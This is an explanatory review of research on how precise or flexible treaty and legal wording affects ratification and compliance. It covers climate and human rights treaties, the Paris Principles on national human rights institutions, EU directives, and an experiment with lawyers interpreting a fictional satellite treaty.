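Exact targets probably reduce a treaty's membership, though the range is wide enough for the loss to be trivial or severe. Under the earlier formula, a treaty that loses 30 per cent of its members must achieve about 43 per cent more change in each remaining one to produce the same total change, if the missing countries are typical. They may not be, and the model gives every ratification equal weight, whether the country is a large polluter or a small island state.

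The effect of assistance is much larger. Taken literally, the coefficients imply that a treaty with both targets and aid for developing countries would attract about five times as many ratifications as one with neither. That figure is unreliable because negotiators tend to include aid when they want many rich and poor countries to join, a problem Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge. Still, even treaties in the sample with exact targets had many members when they offered aid. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which has a fund for poorer countries.

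The model predicts 118 ratifications for the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set general aims, and 64 for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which gave industrialised countries numerical limits. Comparing these totals directly can be misleading, because almost all of the gap arises from the periods the model covers, 14 years for the convention and eight for Kyoto. The coefficients imply similar annual rates, about 8.5 ratifications for the convention and 8.1 for Kyoto. Kyoto's targets lower its prediction, but its use of an existing secretariat nearly offsets this. Both treaties received more ratifications than predicted, 170 for the convention and 109 for Kyoto.

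The coding is based on whether a treaty contains numbers, so it misses exact bans without a quota. Bernauer and colleagues first tried finer scales, but most treaties did not fit the categories and the coding became much less reliable. Treaties with numbers also tend to require more of their members, so the states that did not join may have objected to the size of the required cuts rather than to exact wording.

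Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers do not necessarily have to weaken treaties to attract members. Monitoring and enforcement clauses did not seem to put countries off, although the researchers concede that many such clauses may exist only on paper. Their results held when they tested rich and poor, large and small, and democratic and autocratic countries separately. They suspect that their figure understates how much targets deter countries, because negotiators seeking a large membership may have softened the targets before countries decided whether to ratify. The sample also leaves out negotiations that collapsed, some of them perhaps over targets.

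### Demanding human rights treaties

The deterrent effect also appears in human rights, where states are less likely to ratify treaties with a larger number of demanding obligations. The ten core global human rights treaties differ widely in how many they contain. Political scientists had two coders independently classify the obligations in each provision by how precise and strong they were and whether they required action at home. The torture convention, for instance, obliges its members to make torture a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects.

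States could in principle join a demanding treaty with reservations about the hard parts, but they seldom do. The average reservation rate is about 1.3 per cent. States are less likely to ratify more demanding treaties, even after accounting for reservations, and less likely to ratify them without reservations. Some governments that object to a few duties therefore seem to stay out of the treaty altogether.

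This result supports the idea that governments read treaties before joining them and consider what they would have to do. It is limited as evidence on precision because the measure combines exact wording with strong wording. A treaty that says "shall" scores as more demanding than one that says "shall endeavour to", even if both describe the conduct equally clearly. The measure also counts obligations, and a longer treaty can contain more of them because it covers more subjects. A longer list does give opponents in court or parliament more grounds for complaint, which is part of the theory behind the measure, but the obligations on it need not be precisely worded.

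### A precision index for climate and ozone agreements

In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2020) used a large panel of countries from 1980 to 2018 to study five agreements: the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Countries were less likely to ratify the vaguer agreements, and when they did, carbon dioxide emissions were higher.

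Their theory assumes that governments differ in how well they can carry out policy, or "institutional capacity", and that each knows its own capacity better than the others do. A moderator who represents the interests of the agreement chooses how precise to make the text. An exact text pushes countries towards the best policy but exposes those that fall short, and visible failures make the agreement look unimportant. A vague text gives each government room to adapt, but a government may use that room to do little. The model predicts that wealthy countries negotiating among themselves can have both precision and wide membership. It also predicts that when most of the countries have weak institutions, or capacities are spread evenly from weak to strong, negotiators have to give up some precision to get more members.

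Kassab and Zaki's finding on ratification appears to contradict Bernauer and colleagues, who found that targets deter members. One likely reason is Kassab and Zaki's precision index, whose six criteria include monitoring, penalties and incentives for developing countries as well as numerical targets and timetables. Help for developing countries raised ratification more than any other feature in the environmental sample. An offer of money can therefore both raise an agreement's precision score and attract members.

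The link to emissions is also hard to interpret. Two of the five agreements protect the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol's schedule limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons, not carbon dioxide. Kyoto's numerical limits applied only to industrialised countries, where emissions may have been levelling off for other reasons. With only five agreements, the result could also be due to chance. Five agreements form ten possible pairs, so if Montreal and Kyoto are the two precise agreements, they would have the two best results by luck alone one time in ten. Adding more countries or years to the data would not change those odds.

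### Do treaties change states or sort them?

Researchers have to account for the selection effect before they can assess how a treaty's wording affects behaviour. Simmons distinguishes screening, where the burdens of joining deter governments that do not intend to comply, from constraint, where the consequences of a breach deter governments that have joined from violating the treaty. A treaty changes behaviour only through constraint.

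Political scientists have disagreed about whether Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund restrains the governments that accept it. Members choose when to accept the article, and those that do promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as buying imports. In 2000, Simmons published evidence that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and took this as a sign that the legal commitment held them back.

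Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that Article VIII might only have screened states, attracting those that would have complied anyway. For example, a new finance minister who believes in open markets might accept the article and remove the remaining restrictions, but would have removed them without it. Researchers can control for income or reserves, but they can't observe the minister's beliefs. Von Stein built a statistical model in which such hidden factors could affect both the decision to accept and later conduct. With those factors included, the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

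Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out a real effect. They also objected that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors were distributed. They instead used matching, comparing countries that had accepted with similar countries that had not, and again found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate.

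Matching makes countries similar only in the characteristics researchers have recorded, so it cannot rule out von Stein's unobserved minister. Her model tries to account for the minister, but its results depend on mathematical assumptions that nobody can check directly. The most reasonable conclusion is that Article VIII may have constrained some governments, though how much is uncertain. The dispute was not about precision, because every government that accepted the article accepted the same wording.

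Researchers have had a similar argument about human rights treaties. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over several decades and found that those that ratified treaties often had worse human rights ratings than she would otherwise have expected. She suggested that ratifying lets a government express support for human rights and relieves pressure for real change, since few treaties have effective monitoring. Hoffman's team later gave much the same explanation for why authoritarian governments sign the torture convention.

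Simmons was more hopeful in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She argued that treaties work through people inside the country, by putting issues on the legislature's agenda, giving lawyers something to cite in court and encouraging groups to organise. She found the clearest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships, where citizens had both a reason to demand rights and some chance of getting them. An average across all countries could easily hide such an effect. A precise text might help those lawyers more than a vague one, but Simmons mainly compared countries under the same treaty, so her evidence cannot establish that.

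Part of the disagreement is about the data. Chilton and Posner warn that features of the data can lead researchers to credit treaties with improvements they did not cause. As an example, they compare the number of ratifications of the torture convention between 1950 and 2010 with an index of state repression by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. The number of ratifications hardly ever falls, because countries rarely leave. If governments were also becoming less repressive for other reasons, the two lines would rise together even if the convention did nothing.

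Fariss's own work points to an error in the opposite direction. Many ratings rely on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose staff have, over time, looked harder for abuses and counted more kinds of conduct as abuse. A country could therefore improve while its rating stayed the same. His index corrects for these rising standards, and when it is used, the torture convention is associated with better conduct rather than worse. Older studies that used uncorrected ratings may have attributed the effects of more careful reporting to treaties. Some of the evidence against the Convention on the Rights of the Child in Hoffman's review comes from ratings based on Amnesty's reports.

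### Many countries but few texts

Large samples can contain less evidence about the effect of wording than their size suggests. A study that followed 190 countries for 30 years under ten treaties would have 57,000 observations, which is plenty for studying how wealth or democracy affects compliance. But every member of a treaty has agreed to the same text, reservations aside, so the study would include only ten different texts. If the three most precise treaties were also the newest, or the only ones with active committees, statistical analysis could not fully separate the effect of precise wording from the effects of age or committees.

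Researchers usually control for unmeasured differences between treaties by giving each treaty its own baseline. This is a sensible way to study whether members behave better than outsiders, but it removes any effect of precision from the results, because a treaty's overall precision is part of its baseline. Without separate baselines, a study can estimate an effect of precision, though the estimate may include the effects of other differences between treaties.

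The environmental sample eases this problem for ratification because it contains 211 texts. Its estimate that targets reduce membership by roughly 30 per cent is the best available starting point for a forecast, though a forecaster should adjust it for how much the targets demand and whether poorer countries get help. Studies of behaviour need a similar range of texts, and outcomes that researchers can measure the same way under each. The International Labour Organization has adopted more than 190 conventions, so labour law offers researchers more texts to compare than most fields do.

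Researchers can also compare clauses within a single treaty. If one article tells states to "take appropriate measures" and another sets a deadline, both have the same members, the same date and usually the same monitoring body. A country's wealth, politics and reasons for joining can explain why it carried out one clause and neglected the other only if they affect the two subjects differently. Selection can still bias the comparison, because negotiators chose which clause to make exact, but many of the differences between whole treaties are removed.

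## Firm and flexible clauses within the same instrument

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, compared firm and flexible clauses within a single instrument. In their example, a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical is firm because it is exact, mandatory and unconditional. Negotiators can make it flexible by asking for "substantial quantities" instead, by asking states only to make efforts, or by adding an exception for national security. A state that destroys 500 tons has plainly broken the firm version but could argue that it has complied with any of the flexible ones.

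Negotiators usually put demanding tasks in flexible wording, so when governments neglect those tasks, either the difficulty or the wording may be the reason. Linos and Pegram therefore studied a text that governments had hardly any chance to dilute, the Paris Principles of 1991, which tell countries how to design a national human rights institution. The UN General Assembly adopted them as a non-binding resolution addressed to all states. No clause is more binding than another, and because governments do not ratify resolutions, the Principles are not limited to states that chose to join. Governments did choose whether to set up an institution, and the study covers only those that did.

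### A text written in three days

National human rights institutions are independent public agencies that monitor a government's human rights record. Most can receive complaints from individuals, and many review draft laws. In 1991 there were two loose types. A commission has several members, studies whole situations and advises on legislation, while an ombudsman is a single official who investigates citizens' grievances against the administration.

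That October the UN held a workshop in Paris to encourage the existing institutions and help them cooperate. Few people expected it to produce a document, so many governments stayed away. Fifty people from 35 countries came, most of them from national institutions, campaign groups and international bodies. They spent two days describing how their institutions worked. Meanwhile four of them, from the institutions of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, privately wrote a draft. It appeared on the last day, and the meeting adopted it unanimously without debate. The General Assembly endorsed it in December 1993, unchanged and without a vote. Some observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

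Diplomats negotiating a human rights agreement normally spend years protecting their governments' room for manoeuvre. The four drafters in Paris did not represent governments, had three days, and knew little about what other countries would find hard. They would therefore have struggled to reserve firm wording for easy tasks, even if they had wanted to.

The drafters made mistakes because they knew little about Latin America's ombudsman model, and hardly anyone from the region's ombudsman offices attended the talks. Someone close to the talks told Linos and Pegram that "we literally did not know that the Spanish Defensor del Pueblo existed", referring to the office on which much of Latin America had based its own. The drafters therefore tended to put typical ombudsman powers in optional clauses or leave them out.

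This ignorance helps the study because it was unrelated to how hard each power was to grant. But it also means that the firm clauses mostly describe commissions. If commissions were becoming popular in the 1990s for some other reason, their features would have spread whatever the wording. The statistics account for how common each feature was before Paris, but that does not rule out a later change in the popularity of commissions.

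### Were the firm clauses easier to carry out?

Linos and Pegram coded 22 safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries, based on each institution's design at its founding. The Principles recommend eight of the safeguards in firm language and nine in flexible language. The other five were on the agenda in Paris, but the drafters ran out of time and omitted them. A second legal scholar sorted the safeguards independently and put 21 of the 22 in the same groups.

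Linos and Pegram classify clauses as firm or flexible mostly by whether they use "shall" or "may". They give an example of each in a short account for Good Authority, a political science website. An institution "shall be given" as broad a mandate as possible, but "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints". The first clause is mandatory but inexact, because it doesn't define how broad the mandate must be. The second is optional, though the power it describes is quite clear. The study is therefore better evidence about mandatory and optional wording than about detail.

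To check that the firm clauses were not simply the easy or trivial ones, Linos and Pegram compared the three groups in several ways.

| | Firm | Flexible | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of safeguards | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Average share of earlier institutions with the safeguard | 63% | 64% | 48% |
| Share that appeared in an abandoned UN template of 1978 | 75% | 56% | 80% |
| Controversy score, from the minutes of the Paris meeting | 0.63 | 0.67 | not discussed |
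| Importance, as experts rated it (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Difficulty, as experts rated it (out of 5) | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.22 |

Experts rated the firm safeguards (first column) as slightly more important than the flexible ones and just as difficult, which suggests that the drafters did not save firm wording for easy, unimportant tasks. These ratings are the weakest of the checks, because the 36 experts gave them about twenty years after the Principles appeared, and the text may have shaped their view of what was important. The figures for earlier institutions and the 1978 template don't have this problem, but they are coarse. The 75 per cent figure for firm safeguards is six out of eight, so counting one safeguard differently would change it by more than 12 points.

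### What governments adopted

The main comparison covers only institutions that governments founded after the Paris meeting. The table gives the estimated probability that a new institution would include a given safeguard, controlling for factors such as how common the safeguard already was and the country's wealth and level of democracy.

| | Omitted from the Principles | Firmly worded | Difference |
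|---|---|---|---|
| All 62 countries | 0.55 | 0.74 | +0.19 |
| 41 democracies | 0.60 | 0.73 | +0.13 |
| 21 authoritarian states | 0.42 | 0.81 | +0.39 |

Flexible wording did no better than omission in any of the three groups. Negotiators often accept "may" because they assume a weak clause will achieve at least a little, but this result suggests that it may achieve nothing.

A second version of the analysis compares safeguards only within the same country, which removes every fixed difference between countries. Across 71 countries, firm wording multiplied the odds of adoption by about 3.1 (95 per cent range 2.2 to 4.5, calculated from the published standard error). Flexible wording multiplied them by 0.97 (range 0.70 to 1.35). Flexible wording may therefore have slightly raised or lowered the odds, but the data are not consistent with an effect close to that of firm wording.

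Those ranges are probably too narrow. The analysis uses 1,539 combinations of country and safeguard, but there are only 22 safeguards, and each has the same wording in every country, so there are again many countries but few texts. The standard errors allow for similarities within a country but not for something that made one safeguard popular everywhere, such as a donor's enthusiasm for public education. Linos and Pegram partly addressed this by examining each safeguard separately. Nearly every firmly worded safeguard that was not already widespread became more common, and almost none of the others did. For example, 63 per cent of institutions founded before the Paris Principles had the power to advise on legislation, compared with 79 per cent of those founded after them.

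Authoritarian states followed the firm clauses closely. Linos and Pegram suggest that these governments face strong criticism of their human rights record and want an institution that meets the international standard, but fear one that is too powerful. They can satisfy both concerns by giving the institution almost everything the text requires and little else.

### Effort may shift to firmly worded tasks

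Linos and Pegram considered whether a weak clause could lead governments to do less on the task it covers. A government with limited money or willingness may put more effort into firmly worded tasks, where monitors can easily spot a failure, and less into weakly worded ones. It can then claim that it has substantially complied. Most earlier writers had assumed that a weak clause would move governments a little in the intended direction or, at worst, have no effect.

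To test this, they compared institutions founded before and after the Paris meeting. In democracies, the probability of having a firmly worded safeguard rose from 0.65 to 0.76, while the probability of having a flexibly worded one barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. In authoritarian states, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.81 for firmly worded safeguards but fell from 0.64 to 0.44 for flexibly worded ones.

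An average authoritarian institution gained roughly 1.3 of the eight firm safeguards (8 × 0.16) and lost roughly 1.8 of the nine flexible ones (9 × 0.20). On these figures, its citizens got a slightly weaker institution than before, but one that fitted the international standard better. Across all countries, Linos and Pegram (2016) reported in *Architects of Their Own Making* that institutions founded after the UN's endorsement had just as many safeguards as earlier ones. So the total held steady while the mix changed, as one would expect if governments were trading some safeguards for others.

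Linos and Pegram call the before-and-after comparison more tentative than the main one because the earlier and later groups contain different countries. A government founds such an institution only once, so nobody can compare what Morocco would have built in 1985 with what it would have built in 2005. The two groups had similar wealth, democracy and human rights records, but they could differ in ways the data do not capture. The sample sizes also imply that the earlier authoritarian group contains only about nine countries.

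The authoritarian figures may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the authoritarian governments that acted later wanted weaker institutions. On this explanation, the firm clauses prevented them from cutting back on eight points, the optional clauses failed to stop other cuts, and no effort shifted. Safeguards that the Principles did not mention became rarer too, which fits this explanation, though that fall was not statistically significant. The difference matters to negotiators because a new firm clause can damage whatever the text leaves optional or leaves out only if governments do shift effort.

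Linos and Pegram see a similar risk in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which has firm wording on long-term emission cuts but asks governments to plan for the effects of warming only "as appropriate". They warn that governments may concentrate on cutting emissions and neglect this planning. This is a prediction based on the human rights study, not a finding about climate policy.

### Chile's missing complaints power

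Chile's parliament openly debated the wording when it created a national human rights institution in 2009. Linos and Pegram chose the country as a difficult test because most of its neighbours already had ombudsmen, which Chile would probably have copied without the Paris Principles. Instead it set up a commission, and the president said that the law "strictly adheres" to the Principles. The new institute has representatives of civil society, a mandate to work with international organisations and authority to help bring national law into line with human rights standards. The Principles firmly recommend all three features, which were rare in the region's older institutions.

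Chile's institute cannot receive complaints from individuals, although 94 per cent of the institutions founded before the Paris Principles could. Antonio Viera-Gallo, the minister who defended the bill, argued that this power was "not indispensable" under the Principles. The UN human rights representative for Latin America objected that the institute would be the only one in the region without it. Campaigners therefore, unusually, asked parliament not to follow an international standard too closely, because the regional custom was stronger. Chile also let its president appoint two of the institute's seven council members, and the Principles only weakly discourage government representation.

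The debate shows how an optional clause can help opponents, since Viera-Gallo could present a weaker institution as one that fully met the standard. It doesn't prove that the word "may" caused the omission. Conservatives had delayed the institute for years, fearing that it would reopen the crimes of the Pinochet dictatorship and campaign against the amnesty laws. Viera-Gallo also argued that prosecutors already had a near-monopoly over such matters. If the clause had used "shall", the government might have granted the power, or it might have stopped boasting about the Principles. Chile was a democracy by then, so the split between firm and flexible clauses is not confined to authoritarian states.

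### Why firm wording may have worked

Governments had a specific reason to follow the firm clauses. An international network of national human rights institutions, now called the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, reviews its members and gave an A to those with all the firmly recommended features. The grade brings speaking rights in some UN bodies, but Linos and Pegram found no sign that foreign aid or loans depended directly on it. They suspect it helped mainly by giving local campaigners a simple verdict to publicise. The network can also take a grade away, as it did with the institutions of Sri Lanka in 2007 and Venezuela in 2015.

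The large effect of firm wording may come from the wording and outside review together. A reviewer can check whether an institution has a feature that the text requires, but can hardly mark it down for lacking one that the text merely permits. Without outside review, firm wording might achieve much less. The study cannot separate the two effects, because the same network graded every institution against the same text.

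Firm wording may also have discouraged some countries from creating a human rights institution. Linos and Pegram examined a dozen countries where they would have expected an active institution but found none. In most of them, civil war, dictatorship or isolation would probably have prevented any such institution, however flexible the template. But Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have acted sooner if the firm clauses had been looser. These three countries contain a large share of the world's population, so the loss could be considerable if their institutions would have been worth having.

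The unusual drafting makes the study credible but limits what it can predict. Nobody fought over the wording in Paris. In an ordinary negotiation, a clause uses "may" because some governments refused "shall", and those that lose such a fight may later resist the firm clause or stay out of the agreement. Thomas Franck's theory of legitimacy suggests the opposite bias. Governments that had no say in the text should feel less bound by it, so firm clauses they had negotiated themselves would work even better. Linos and Pegram lean towards this view, but add that the finding on flexible clauses may not carry over so well, presumably because governments might take an optional clause more seriously if they had bargained for it. The study covers only one text, so it cannot settle the question.

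### From the design of institutions to their work

All these results concern how governments designed their human rights institutions, which is a form of domestic uptake. A government can grant every safeguard on paper and still ignore the institution's reports. In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, Linos and Pegram (2017) used statistics and case studies to test whether the safeguards make institutions more effective. They found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to effectiveness, even in authoritarian states and countries in transition. In their earlier survey, experts also gave higher ratings to institutions with more of the 22 safeguards, and this held among authoritarian states alone. But some of those experts ran such institutions themselves, and governments that grant more safeguards may also be more willing to listen.

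The power to hear complaints proved particularly useful because it helps an institution build broad public support. The usual example is Peru's ombudsman, whose caseload grew from 16,478 in 1997 to 130,616 in 2016, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?* Its staff used the complaints to identify wider patterns of abuse. The group cautions that the benefit is "not straightforward". A growing caseload shows that people trust the office, and perhaps that they have more to complain about, but it doesn't show how many of them got redress.

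The drafters in Paris had made this power optional. If the 2017 finding is right, flexible wording did more harm than a count of missing safeguards suggests, because governments could leave out one of the most valuable safeguards and still claim to meet the standard. The finding would also point to a risk in firm wording, which directs governments towards whatever the drafters happened to think of. Here, four people with little time and little knowledge of the ombudsman model made that choice for more than a hundred countries.

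### How much discretion EU directives leave

European Union law offers far more texts to compare, all of them binding. An EU directive obliges member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how. Each government must write the directive into national law (transposition) by a deadline, and the European Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that does so late or badly. Directives vary widely in how much discretion they leave governments, while the states and the enforcer stay much the same. This comparison is less controlled than one between clauses of a single text, because directives also differ in subject, age and how much change they require.

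Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui (2007), in *The paradox of compliance*, found that states were more likely to infringe a directive when they disagreed with it and it left them little discretion. But more discretion tended to lead to longer delays in transposition. This is probably because a government that dislikes a directive and has no room to adapt it must either pass a law it doesn't want or break the rule. With more room, it can look for a lawful version it can accept, but ministries, parties and lobbies can then argue over what that version should be.

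Timing within a government's term also seems to matter. *Strategic Incentives, Discretion and the Implementation of EU Directives* (Toshkov, Yordanova and Zhelyazkova, 2013) covered every directive due for transposition between 2004 and 2010. Its model predicted that discretion would make punctual transposition more likely late in a government's term and have much less effect early on, and the data broadly fit that prediction. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that discretion causes delay. The two studies used different periods and methods, and discretion may well slow some governments down while helping others to finish.

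Selection is a problem here too. *Differentiation through flexibility in implementation* (2023), a study of 164 directives adopted between 2006 and 2015, treats discretion as a possible way to accommodate differences among member states. If negotiators grant discretion on subjects where national systems differ most, those directives would take longer to transpose even if their wording were tighter.

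### Longer and more complex directives

Studies of whether complex directives are harder to carry out also produced conflicting results for years. Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner (2024), in *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union*, reviewed 15 earlier studies. In one of them, covering 106 transport directives in five countries, Kaeding found that complexity greatly increased delay. Haverland and Romeijn found no effect for 67 social policy directives, and Mastenbroek found that the Netherlands transposed more complex directives faster. Zhelyazkova's 2013 study came closest to the Paris Principles design because it compared 136 provisions from four directives. It found only a weak and unstable tendency for complex provisions to be transposed incorrectly.

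Part of the trouble was that most of these studies measured directives by counting recitals, the opening paragraphs that give a directive's reasons. Recitals have no legal force of their own, and politicians increasingly use them to send messages. Haag and colleagues instead scored the articles that governments must transpose, combining their level of detail, readability, range of concepts and links to each other and to other laws.

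They applied this score to 998 directives from 1994 to 2022, with up to 20,509 cases of a country transposing a directive. Governments were more likely to report at least some national measure for complex directives, but they transposed these directives later and faced more infringement proceedings. Countries with more capable administrations coped somewhat better. This supports the worry that officials need time and skill to work through detailed texts.

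Haag and colleagues' study of directive complexity and infringement proceedings is weaker evidence that exact duties fail. A directive can score as complex because its sentences are hard to read or because it refers to many other laws, and neither makes a duty more exact. The European Commission may also open more proceedings over exact duties because breaches are easier to prove, even if governments behave no worse. Haag and colleagues found that, as directives became more complex, Eurosceptic governments attracted fewer proceedings than pro-European ones, and they suggest that the Commission may choose its cases strategically.

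### Do national adjustments improve practice?

Discretion could still be worth some delay if governments used it to fit a directive to local conditions. Zhelyazkova and Thomann (2022), in *'I did it my way'*, tested this for 17 directives in 27 countries, using outside consultants' reports on how well each directive worked in practice. They distinguished between adding more rules than the directive required and setting stricter requirements. For example, one directive requires governments to penalise companies that transport illegal immigrants. A country adds rules if it creates several kinds of penalty where the directive requires only one. It makes the requirement stricter if it sets a minimum or maximum fine instead of leaving that to officials.

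Compliance in practice was worse where there were extra rules and better where requirements were stricter. Zhelyazkova and Thomann argue that each extra rule takes staff and money and gives officials another chance to make mistakes, especially if they are unsure whether to follow the national rule or the European one, while a stricter requirement tells them more clearly what to do. Copying the directive word for word was not the best approach. They also cite earlier research in which officials complied better in practice when national law had left out important parts of a directive.

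These findings come from 277 pairs of directives and countries, and ten of the 17 directives concern justice and home affairs. Governments that choose stricter requirements may also care more about the subject, although the analysis included controls intended to account for their preferences. The distinction is still useful for discussing "detailed" law, because a national law can become longer without making officials' duties clearer. Adding a single number can settle a question that several extra paragraphs would leave open.

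## An experiment with lawyers, and two chemical weapons treaties

Canfil tested whether general wording, meaning broad categories, helps an old treaty cover new technology. In the experiment, 450 lawyers and advanced law students advised on whether a fictional treaty applied to a new kind of satellite. Each participant read a randomly assigned version of the treaty. This avoids the selection effect found in comparisons of real agreements, whose wording researchers cannot assign at random.

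### The satellite treaty

The story takes place in 2039, when satellites crowd the space around the Earth. Every country has ratified an Orbital Convention that allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. The treaty has no provisions for withdrawing or for settling disputes. One country has already reached its limit of restricted satellites and has invented a new satellite called XNS, which it can launch lawfully only if XNS counts as permitted.

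Canfil used two versions each of the treaty's wording, the technology and the client, making eight conditions. The specific version of the treaty defines a restricted satellite using the term "planetary barycenter", roughly the centre of mass of a planet and its moons. The general version doesn't mention planets and refers to a "gravitational centerpoint", a broader category that includes planetary barycentres.

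The familiar version of XNS differs from earlier satellites only in small ways, such as returning to its starting point on some passes but not all. The new version never exactly repeats its path, and its orbit depends on the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon. Real spacecraft have used such orbits, but few people outside the field know about them.

Some participants advised a neutral UN registration authority, which asked for an unbiased assessment. The others advised the government that had invented XNS, and it told them the satellite was a "top national priority". All participants wrote a legal brief and competed for about $25,000 in prizes for clear, logical and persuasive work. Canfil suggested spending half an hour, but the median participant spent more than two hours.

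### How the lawyers read it

Participants said whether the treaty restricted XNS and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Canfil multiplied the two answers, so a score of 3 means a very confident yes, −3 means a very confident no, and 0 means the participant didn't know. The table shows the average score in each condition, calculated from the regression results in Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*.

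| Treaty and satellite | Neutral authority | Inventor's government |
|---|---|---|
| Specific text, familiar satellite | 2.06 | 2.08 |
| Specific text, new satellite | −2.04 | −2.30 |
| General text, familiar satellite | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| General text, new satellite | 1.07 | 0.94 |

Specific wording produced the strictest advice on the familiar satellite and the most permissive advice on the new one. Averaged over both clients, it raised the score by 1.63 points when the satellite was familiar and lowered it by 3.18 points when the satellite was new. The difference between these two effects is the interaction coefficient, −4.81. Lawyers who read the specific text typically argued that only a formal amendment could restrict the new satellite. Under the general text, the score was slightly higher for the new satellite than for the familiar one, by 0.58 points.

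These figures suggest that specific wording would lead to stricter advice if the technology never changed, but that general wording would be stricter on average once more than about a third of cases (1.63 ÷ 4.81 = 0.34) involved something as new as XNS. This rough calculation gives every case equal weight, though one new weapon could matter more than a hundred routine decisions.

The client's interests made little difference to the direction of the advice. Working for the inventor's government lowered the score by 0.26 on average, with a 95 per cent range from −0.60 to +0.09, so a modest effect remains possible. The largest drop, from 0.75 to 0.13, came when the text was general and the satellite familiar. That drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the lawyers in that group were almost evenly divided.

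Among participants who favoured restriction, the client they advised affected their reasons more than their conclusion. Advisers to the neutral authority relied more on the plain meaning of the treaty, while advisers to the government wrote more about credibility and legitimacy. One government adviser warned that "other countries will still likely view XNS as restricted". Simmons argued that precise wording makes a breach hard to deny, but general wording did this better for the new satellite.

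Participants who read the general text disagreed with each other more than those who read the specific text, although Canfil describes the effect of general wording as convergence. The published statistics imply a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2.2 points within the general-text conditions, compared with about 1.4 within the specific ones. An average near 0.7 with a spread of 2.2 is roughly what one would see if two-thirds of the lawyers said yes and a third said no, most of them fairly confidently. A government that wanted to launch XNS under the general text would probably not have to ask many lawyers to find one whose reading allowed it.

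### From legal advice to state conduct

Some of this disagreement may come from vague clauses. Only two of the four provisions in the general version used general terms, and Canfil deliberately made the other two vague. Canfil reasoned that vagueness would make readers disagree more, so any agreement would be stronger evidence for generality. That is a fair argument, but the experiment therefore compares a specific text with one that mixes general and vague provisions. Separating the two effects would require one version with broad but clear terms and another with narrow but vague ones.

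Canfil also wrote the specific text so that it might not cover the new satellite. A specific rule about some other feature, such as weight, would have covered XNS whatever its orbit. The coefficient of −4.81 therefore measures the damage when exact wording does not cover a new invention. A forecaster would still have to estimate how often that happens.

The theory also depends on the general words being part of a prohibition. It relies on the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 court case, that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, so a broader ban leaves them free to do less. By the same logic, a broadly worded exemption should also cover new technology, which would weaken the treaty as technology changes.

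Canfil recruited nearly all the participants through American law schools, though they came from 62 countries and about three in ten were not US citizens. Their median age was 25, and 60 per cent were still enrolled. Canfil counts 41 per cent as practitioners, including third-year law students. Older or more experienced participants did not give noticeably different answers, but few of them are likely to have spent long advising a government.

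A contestant also risks very little by disappointing an imaginary client. Real governments can ignore their lawyers, replace them or ask them only for the best defence of a decision already made. Canfil acknowledges this, citing an order by President Trump that forbids US government lawyers to contradict the president's or attorney general's view of the law. Canfil therefore added two historical cases in which governments had to decide whether an existing treaty covered a new weapon.

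### Tear gas in Vietnam

In March 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used riot control agents in combat. These were much stronger than ordinary tear gas. One of them, DM, caused vomiting and killed at least 1 to 2 per cent of the people exposed to it. The Geneva Protocol banned poisonous gases and "all analogous" materials but did not mention tear gas, and its members had continued to use tear gas for policing.

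American officials expected the criticism to pass. Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that the agents were more humane than ordinary weapons, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara walked through a cloud of tear gas to show that the effects wore off. But the protocol makes no exception for gases that rarely kill, and even close allies complained. According to Canfil, President Lyndon Johnson then required the army to get his approval before using the agents, although the United States had not ratified the protocol.

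In 1969 Richard Nixon's government wanted to ratify the Geneva Protocol to gain influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. An official review concluded that "probably the balance of opinion" favoured the view that the protocol covered tear gas. The United States could persuade only two allies, Australia and Portugal, to support the opposite view openly. It could have ratified with a reservation for tear gas, but officials thought this would amount to announcing that American forces had broken the rule. In 1975 Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, apart from some defensive uses, and the United States ratified the protocol.

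Canfil's account is good evidence that broad wording can restrain a government that would prefer a narrow reading. But the restraint took ten years, and American combat troops had left Vietnam by 1975, so giving up the weapon was easier. Ford also avoided admitting that the protocol covered tear gas. And the weapon was a stronger version of the tear gas armies had used in the First World War, so the drafters could have foreseen it.

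Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the copy published by NTI, explicitly commits each party "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". Canfil reports that American officials later rejected proposals to use such agents in Afghanistan, and treats this as a sign of the Geneva Protocol's lasting strength. By then the United States had also accepted the Convention's explicit clause, which could explain the decision equally well.

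### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union secretly developed nerve agents known as novichoks during the Cold War. In March 2018 an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to the UK. Canfil presents this as a failure of exact wording. In Canfil's account, the Convention's list of banned chemicals did not include novichok, so other members "could not find Russia in breach" until they had negotiated an amendment. Canfil argues that a general ban on nerve agents would have deprived Russia of this excuse.

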